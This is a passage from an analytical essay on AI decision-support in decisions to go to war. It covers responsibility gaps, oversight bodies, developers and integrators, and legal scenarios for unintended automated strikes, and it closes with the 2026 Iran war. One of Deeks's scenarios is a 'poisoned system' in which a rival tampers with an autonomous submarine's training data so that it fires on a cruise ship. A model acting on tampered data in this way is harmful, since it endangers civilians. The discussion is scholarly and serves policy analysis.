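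Whether the body would have prevented the mistaken strike depends on who its members were and when they did their work. One member would need to understand error rates, and another would need to know the rival well enough to judge whether 1 in 1,000 was a sensible starting point. They would also have to settle this in advance, because a missile warning leaves no time to convene a committee. The body would therefore be most useful for deciding what the system may advise on and how it must present an alarm.

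### Whether the proposal is fair, and whether it is needed

The most obvious complaint is that it is unfair to make people answer for what they could not control. Suppose the officer in the example tested everything properly and the alarm was one of the 1% that nobody could have prevented. Punishing her would make her what the researcher Madeleine Elish calls a moral crumple zone, the person who absorbs the blame when an automated system fails. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (2025) similarly warns of "scapegoating", because arrangements that put a person in the loop often fail for reasons outside that person's control.

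One reply is that humans never lost control. *The Start Button Problem* (2025) argues that the commander who activates a weapon remains open to blame because nothing would have happened without that decision. This is true but limited, because activating the weapon gives the commander control over whether it runs, and much less over what it does afterwards.

A better reply separates answering for a harm from deserving punishment for it. *Can we bridge AI’s responsibility gap at will?* rejects the idea that a commander can accept blame and punishment in advance for whatever an autonomous weapon does. It defends a more modest idea, that people can make themselves answerable for the harm, even after it has happened. An answerable officer would have to explain what went wrong, and perhaps apologise and help to put it right, without anyone pretending that she was at fault. If proxy responsibility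 means this, the complaint loses most of its force. (It may also strike the families of the dead as rather little.)

International law already does something similar for states. *Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems* (2026) bases a state's legal responsibility on one of its organs having authorised the system, so no one has to show that the state controlled each of the system's actions. But this settles responsibility only between states, and it doesn't require the record of the authorisation to reach a legislature, an independent oversight body or the public. The paper also points out that democracies already have bodies that receive classified material. Sienknecht's oversight body would be stronger if it had to report to one of them, since a government can ignore private advice.

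A new committee might also bring back the problem of many hands. After the mistaken strike, the leader could say that the oversight body had cleared the system, and its members could say that they only gave advice. Sienknecht's best defence is that the body exists so that individuals can be held responsible. That defence works if named members vouch for particular judgements, such as one for the 1% false alarm rate and another for the 1 in 1,000 figure, but not if the body issues an unsigned collective opinion.

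Kiener thinks AI produces an abundance of responsibility, in which many people are responsible for the same harm, and that the difficulty is dealing with so many. On that view, a committee can add a few more responsible people without doing damage, provided it also sorts out who answers for what.

If, as Erskine holds, machines cannot bear responsibility and leaders keep it whatever the machine advises, there may be no responsibility gap to fill. Talk of a gap might even encourage leaders to think that responsibility lies elsewhere, the mistake she warns about. Others agree at least in part. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* (2025) denies that autonomous AI creates a responsibility gap. *Bad, mad, and cooked* (2022), a chapter on teams of soldiers and AI, follows the philosopher Michael Walzer in holding nations responsible for going to war in a way that individual soldiers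 are not.

Filler (2026), in *Responsibility in Machine Age Warfare*, likewise argues that responsibility should stay with the humans who decide when and how to use force, but adds that refusing to use AI can be a moral failing if using it could have reduced harm to civilians. By this reasoning, a leader who ignored a good warning from an AI system would also bear some responsibility.

Erskine is right about the strike in the example, because the leader could have asked what "99%" meant, and a competent adviser could have worked out the 9% in a minute. But blaming the leader doesn't settle who should answer for a screen that was so easy to misread, and proxy responsibility covers those people too. Sienknecht's case is even stronger for automated self-defence, where the leader or a predecessor may have approved the system years earlier and nobody decided anything on the day. Erskine and Sienknecht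 disagree less than their vocabulary suggests, because Erskine's article is about advice, while the responsibility gap Sienknecht describes is widest where no person decides.

### Experts, developers and integrators

Jenny Davis, a sociologist, writes about who should be involved before a decision to go to war is made, rather than who answers for it afterwards. She rejects full automation of such decisions and thinks the usual promise of a human in the loop is too weak because it does not specify which human. She wants "experts in the loop", meaning people who know the subject of the decision, and would not leave the system's output to technicians who know only the system. Governments would have to employ, support and keep training these experts.

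An expert on the rival state could have helped a great deal in the example. The expert might know that the state moves troops every autumn for an exercise, and so be suspicious of an October alarm. But a regional expert might never think to ask how often the system gives false alarms in quiet cases, which a technician would know. Calculating the 9% requires both pieces of knowledge. Davis argues persuasively that the output should not be left to technicians, although an expert will often need a technician's help.

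The Modern War Institute's *Designing Lethal Decisions* is sceptical of the whole approach. When events move quickly, people are under stress, have the same gaps in their information as the system, and can process far less of it. The paper calls the idea that they can reliably correct the system's faults "at best, optimistic". This is a serious problem for missile warnings, but it matters less for a decision that takes weeks, when an expert can telephone an embassy or wait for another satellite pass.

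Engineers have already made many of the important choices by the time any expert sees an alarm. In *Educating AI developers to prevent harmful path dependency*, Chiodo, Müller and Sienknecht say that many AI developers have only a rudimentary ethical understanding of their own systems, and that small flaws can grow into harmful machine-made decisions. Path dependency means that early choices limit later ones. In the example, a developer could have made the system more cautious about raising alarms, so that it caught only 90% of attacks but raised a false alarm in just 0.1% of quiet cases. An alarm would then mean a 47% chance of attack instead of 9%. Someone must choose between these versions, and a government that has built its procedures around one may find it hard to change.

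The proposed remedy is an educational framework of ten "pillars" of responsible AI development, and training in how armed forces will use the systems in practice. This seems sensible, but even a trained developer who has thought hard about the ethics of false alarms has no authority to decide how many attacks a country should be willing to miss. That is a political choice, and someone has to explain it to politicians in terms they understand.

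The same three researchers later gave a similar job to "integrators". *Integrators at war* (Müller, Chiodo and Sienknecht, 2026) divides the people around a military AI system into developers who build it, users such as political leaders and their advisers, and integrators who fit it into the organisation. Integrators might be project managers, lawyers or specialists in how people use machines. They are in a "sandwich position", explaining to developers what users need and to users what the output means. The researchers complain that most discussion leaves integrators out. For instance, NATO's summary of its AI strategy mentions integration only in connection with making systems work together.

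An earlier version of the paper, which Müller, Chiodo and Sienknecht posted in 2025, describes what good integration would involve. Integrators join the first discussions, when politicians and officers are still describing the problem they want to solve, and help to write the specification. They then work with the intelligence services on the training data. After testing, they fit the model in alongside other intelligence sources and teach people to interpret it. They also plan for when it has to be shut down. The researchers say people tend to blame a failure on either "design faults" or "user error" because most discussion overlooks integrators. The mistaken strike could be both, since the developers reported a true figure and the leader misread it.

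Two of the paper's cases show sound technology failing because of how people used it. In 1942 American codebreakers suspected that "AF" in Japanese messages meant Midway. They broadcast a false report that the island was short of water, and the Japanese then reported that AF was short of water, confirming the guess. In a more recent case, American officials discussed a coming operation in Yemen in a group on the messaging app Signal. The group included a journalist because one official's phone had saved the wrong number after an automatic contact suggestion. Müller and colleagues think well-trained integrators would have spotted the danger. They may be right, but they also say the officials should not have been using Signal for this at all, and officials who avoid the approved system will avoid its integrators too.

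Advice on war is harder to manage than codes in one respect, because its failures are harder to detect. A government eventually discovers that its code has been broken, because the enemy acts on what it has read. If a government strikes first because an AI system has interpreted troop movements as preparations for an attack, it is nearly impossible to prove afterwards that the interpretation was wrong. The example stipulates that no attack was coming, but a real leader could insist forever that one was, and an oversight body might never learn which alarms had been false. An inquiry could still find out who produced the 1 in 1,000 estimate, and whether anyone told the leader that the alarm meant a 9% chance of attack.

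## What followed from 2024 to 2026

In July 2024 Erskine and Miller held a second workshop at ANU, along with a one-day roundtable where the researchers tried out their recommendations on Australian officials. The policy report that Erskine later compiled names nine of them, five from the Department of Defence, two from Foreign Affairs and Trade, and one each from the industry and home affairs departments. The officials commented on the drafts, but the authors took sole responsibility for the final text.

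Erskine completed the full report for the Department of Defence in August 2025, having already sent an abridged version to the United Nations, where the Secretary-General was collecting views on military AI. The two versions differ on the editors' fourth complication, AI's effects on organisations. Erskine warned in the abridged version that AI was likely to worsen the existing faults of large organisations, but allowed in the full report that it might degrade or enhance their decisions. The change is small but sensible, since the project had little evidence that AI would do only harm.

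Some of the advice is specific enough for a ministry to act on. Deeks asks Australia and its partners in the Five Eyes intelligence alliance to say publicly how careful a state must be before it uses force. She also wants contracts that let Defence see a supplier's training data, and tests that run the allies' AI systems both with and against each other. Luba Zatsepina of Liverpool John Moores University, a newcomer to the project, asks nuclear states to exchange data and do joint research on AI safety. Australia has no nuclear weapons, so it could do little more than argue for this abroad.

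The roundtable shows that officials were interested in the work, though their government had also funded it. Their interest is not evidence that Australia changed any policy as a result.

### Whether the project influenced diplomacy

In the introduction to their 2026 issue, Erskine and Miller write that diplomats are starting to look beyond weapons to other military uses of AI, and that the articles in their special issue "prompted and foreshadowed" this shift. They rely mainly on two documents.

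In September 2024, a summit on military AI in Seoul produced the Blueprint for Action, a non-binding document that 61 states supported. It lists miscalculation, escalation and a lower "threshold of conflict" among the risks of military AI, and it mentions the UN Charter as well as the law on how wars are fought. It also calls for human control over actions critical to decisions on using nuclear weapons. In December 2024, UN General Assembly resolution 79/239 asked the Secretary-General to gather views on military AI in "areas other than lethal autonomous weapons systems". *Assessing the Role of AI in Determining the Necessity and Proportionality* (Roscini 2026) quotes the resolution's first paragraph, which says that international law, including the Charter, applies at every stage of a military AI system's life.

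Passages in both documents could cover the editors' subject, but neither is specifically about it. "Areas other than" autonomous weapons could mean logistics or the choice of targets. A lower threshold of conflict could mean that AI makes wars cheaper to fight, not that it advises a cabinet to start one. The editors say only that the Blueprint "inches into" their territory.

"Foreshadowed" is fair, because the 2024 issue had called for this attention before the Seoul summit. "Prompted" is much harder to support. The editors credit the 2026 special issue, which came out sixteen months after the summit, although its contributors had drafts by July 2024. As evidence, the editors cite a seven-page summary of the project's recommendations in the Secretary-General's report of June 2025. But the summary doesn't show that the project inspired the resolution that led to the invitation, because the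 Secretary-General had invited comments from scientists, companies and civil society, and the project responded. The Dutch government had also noted in February 2023, before the project's first workshop, that armed forces were using AI "across a range of applications and contexts".

### What the 2026 issue adds

The 2026 issue appeared in January in *Cambridge Forum on AI: Law and Governance*, with an introduction and thirteen articles. Contributors to the 2024 issue wrote or co-wrote eight of the thirteen, so much of the work building on that issue came from people already involved in the project. Sienknecht had also taken *The Prospect of Proxy Responsibility* to a British conference in June 2024. Newcomers built on the earlier articles too. In *Technology and tactics*, Assaad and Williams (2026) base an imagined warning system partly on Zala's discussion of the Cuban missile crisis and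 a Soviet false alarm.

The editors' introduction describes four developments since they began work. The most debatable is what they call the illusion of increasingly "human" AI. They deny that language models deliberate, and they argue that a model that produces a falsehood is working as designed, because it only predicts the next symbol. They write that the models "always make things up" and that the result sometimes happens to be true.

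The editors' description is out of date as a guide to what the models can do. Developers now also train models by rewarding correct answers to problems that have checkable solutions, and the best models can work through a long problem, test the result and correct it. Whether that counts as deliberation is a philosophical question, but a leader should not infer from the editors' description that the advice will be poor. The editors' worry still applies in a different form, because decisions about war rarely have answers that anyone can check. A model may be very reliable at mathematics and write just as fluently about an enemy's intentions, even though nobody could have checked its answers on that subject during training. A minister who has seen the model be right all year would find it hard to notice when its advice is less reliable.

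Later events better support what the editors wrote about the military role of technology companies. In January 2024 OpenAI dropped its general ban on military uses but kept its ban on using its models to develop weapons. Late that year Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI each made agreements with defence contractors. Meta's published rules still prohibited military use of its Llama models, so it in effect made exceptions for its partners. In February 2025 Google removed its promise not to build AI for weapons, and in June the US Army commissioned four technology executives as lieutenant colonels.

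Erskine and Miller argue that these companies help to create the arms race they say they are responding to, partly because talk of a race helps them lobby against regulation. In another of the new articles, Miah Hammond-Errey warns that a few American firms could undermine the autonomy of states that rely on AI to decide whether to go to war. The editors therefore suggest that regulators, who have mostly overlooked decisions about going to war, should consider whether to regulate the companies as well as the states.

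The introduction also argues that AI could change a leader's nuclear calculations without launching weapons or advising a launch, the two risks that have received most of the attention. Constant surveillance with fast analysis could expose mobile missile launchers, and better ocean sensors could expose submarines. The editors do not expect AI to make a disarming first strike possible soon, but they think uncertainty about whether it could would be dangerous enough, because it would add to the incentive to strike first that worries Zala.

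### Deeks on attacks that nobody intended

Deeks asked in 2024 who may delegate a war decision to a machine, and in her 2026 article she examines the legal consequences when the machine gets it wrong. In each of her three scenarios, State A has deployed armed, uncrewed submarines as a form of automated self-defence.

- **The flawed system.** Two of State B's warships pass lawfully through A's waters. The submarines malfunction, classify this as an imminent attack and sink both ships.
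- **The poisoned system.** State B has tampered with the submarines' training data. They mistake a cruise ship from State C, with 1,000 passengers, for a warship about to attack, and fire at it and at a naval centre in C.
- **The competitive systems.** A's submarines meet B's and use sonar to inspect them. B's jam the sonar. A's treat the jamming as hostile and fire warning shots, and B's treat the shots as an attack and sink A's submarines.

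The UN Charter does not specify how careful a state must be before it acts in self-defence. Read strictly, it makes every mistaken strike unlawful, but it can also be read more leniently to excuse an honest and reasonable mistake. The United States suggested something like the lenient reading after the *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner, and several other governments seemed to agree.

Deeks tentatively accepts the lenient reading but expects a lot of a reasonable state. Before deploying such a system, the state would require very high confidence in the system's performance, test it against a rival system and have friendly hackers attack it. If governments think reasonableness requires less than this, she wants them to adopt a stricter standard, an "abundance of caution", that includes the same checks.

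Under the ordinary standard, A might escape responsibility for the flawed system if it could prove it had tested the submarines reasonably. In the competitive case, Deeks thinks both states were probably at fault. Such an encounter might have been a freak event in 2015, but states now use enough uncrewed vessels that each should have foreseen meeting the other's. In the case of the poisoned system, A's responsibility depends largely on when B interfered, because proper testing should have revealed any data B had corrupted beforehand.

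A legal excuse may do little to prevent a war, however. In International Law Studies' *Artificial Intelligence, War, and International Law* (2026), Katie Johnston argues that the "armed attack" threshold does not depend on whether a person or a machine started the attack, or on whether it was a mistake. On that view, C may have suffered an armed attack however careful A had been. Deeks answers that C would have no need to fight back if it believed A's explanation, so A should contact C at once and perhaps let it inspect the forensic evidence. This would be hard for both governments, because A would have to give a country it had just attacked access to a secret weapon, probably within hours, while C was still looking for survivors.

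In the same volume, Roscini, a law professor at the University of Westminster from outside the project, draws on two articles from the 2024 issue, citing Erskine's for its definition of AI and its account of decision-support systems, and Vold's on levels of automation. He argues that necessity and proportionality depend so much on context that programmers would find them very difficult to code. Even if they managed it, he thinks using AI to judge self-defence would bring as many difficulties as advantages.

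In *Artificial Intelligence and the Prohibition on the Use of Force*, Buchan (2026) takes up a question close to Deeks's by asking whether a state breaks the Charter when its AI system uses force that nobody intended. In one of his examples, a drone sent to kill a terrorist abroad misidentifies a face and kills a civilian. In another, someone sticks patterns on a civilian building so that a system mistakes it for a military one. These examples closely resemble Deeks's flawed and poisoned systems, which suggests that lawyers might well have reached this subject without the ANU project.

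### Records, and whether states can learn from them

Logan's 2026 article starts from the fact that officials who deliberate about a war leave minutes and memos, which a later inquiry can use to establish who was responsible. If an AI system replaces part of that process, the records may end at an output that nobody can explain. Logan turns to the rules of evidence in international criminal law rather than calling for more transparent algorithms, as many writers would. She thinks these rules make it possible to apportion accountability without internal records or certainty about what happened.

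This idea is attractive because a government could not escape blame by failing to keep records. Logan's earlier doubts about language models depended partly on what data agencies could get, but this proposal would apply to any system whose reasoning is hard to reconstruct. But somebody still has to apply the rules, and very few decisions to go to war come before a court.

Erskine and Jenny Davis are more concerned with whether a state can correct itself. Their example is Britain's Iraq inquiry, after which the government reviewed how it handles advice and makes decisions on national security. They call this institutional learning, because the organisation changes its own procedures and does not merely rely on wiser individuals. They argue that a state which relies on AI throughout its war decisions may gradually lose this ability, for four reasons:

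- AI disrupts the usual routes by which advice reaches leaders, and with them the habits of review.
- Algorithmic opacity hides why the system gave the advice.
- The state builds automation bias into its procedures, for example by cutting the time allowed for checking an output.
- Systems trained on the past make it harder to recognise new circumstances or options.

They fear that, as a result, a state will respond less to criticism from other states and so comply less with the rules on resort to force. They acknowledge that the ability to learn does not guarantee good behaviour, since a state can review its conduct and decide that it was right.

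The point about procedures is the most convincing of the four, because a ministry could easily remove a check that had found nothing for two years. The point about the past, like Renic's charge of inflexibility, applies less to language models than to older predictive software. States also learn slowly without AI. Britain announced its Iraq inquiry six years after the invasion, and the inquiry published its findings seven years after that.

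Erskine and Davis also cite two attempts to forecast attacks with machine learning. Raven Sentry, a system built by American special forces and Silicon Valley contractors, reportedly predicted insurgent attacks in Afghanistan between 2019 and 2021 with 70 per cent accuracy. That figure means little without the number of false alarms, and insurgents attack far more often than states go to war. The consultancy Rhombus Power says it anticipated Russia's invasion of Ukraine four months ahead, but this is the company's own claim and concerns only one war.

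Assaad and Williams write that, to their knowledge, states do not use AI decision-support systems in decisions on war, except indirectly through intelligence. This is slightly at odds with their editors' word "imminent". In the system they imagine, some models detect departures from peacetime activity and others detect oddities in intelligence and news reports. Both feed a threat analysis, which goes to the leader and to further models that recommend a strategy. An early error could therefore reach the leader twice, once as a warning and again as the basis for a recommended strategy. They add that realistic tests may be impossible until a government has acted and seen the consequences.

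### What the experiments measured

The 2024 articles were mainly conceptual, so Lushenko's experiment with American officers was a useful addition. He varied the features of an imagined AI system to see which ones affected the officers' trust. The results are evidence of the officers' attitudes, but not of whether they would question a bad recommendation in a crisis. The survey also took place a year before the main American AI companies began offering their models to defence agencies.

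The comparison of West Point cadets with the general public came closer to measuring behaviour, but neither experiment tested whether AI advice would make a group of ministers more likely to choose war.

The cadets' lower automation bias gives some support to Yee-Kuang Heng of the University of Tokyo, who argues in the 2026 issue for training decision makers as well as improving the software. He suggests role-playing games and wants institutions to routinely challenge a machine's recommendations. Senior leaders, as he admits, have little time for courses, while the cadets were already full-time students.

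### What the war on Iran shows

The war that began in February 2026 offers real-world evidence, but the published accounts are about how the United States and Israel fought it. Georgia Tech's *US Military Leans Into AI for Attack on Iran* (2026) describes AI helping American forces find and choose targets. The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran* is about the speed of the "kill chain", the steps from finding a target to striking it. O'Connor, writing in late November, also describes AI in targeting but not in the decision to attack. Because of official secrecy, this is weak evidence that AI had no part in that decision.

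The war does illustrate a danger in targeting that the editors also expect in decisions to go to war. On its first day, a strike hit a girls' school in Minab and killed 156 civilians, 120 of them children. According to press reports citing American officials, the causes were old intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. Larry Lewis, a former government adviser on civilian harm, told O'Connor that such deaths often come from false assumptions nobody challenges, and that AI can speed this up. He thinks it matters less whether a person or a machine decides than whether anyone checks the answer afterwards. Erskine and Davis have a similar fear about how states decide to go to war.

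The war also suggests a way AI could affect the resort to force that does not fit neatly into either of the editors' two routes. AI helped American and Israeli forces hit 13,000 targets in the first month. By July the American commander was reportedly telling Washington that his target list was nearly exhausted, and in November Iran was still fighting. Steven Feldstein, the former official, thinks leaders confused the speed and scale of strikes with victory and were surprised when it did not follow. A leader who believes that AI will make a war short has a reason to start one, even if no AI system advises it. The Seoul Blueprint's reference to a lower threshold of conflict would cover this case, and the editors make a similar argument about AI and the nuclear balance. However, Feldstein's remark is about expectations of victory in general, and O'Connor does not report that such a belief led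 President Trump to attack Iran.
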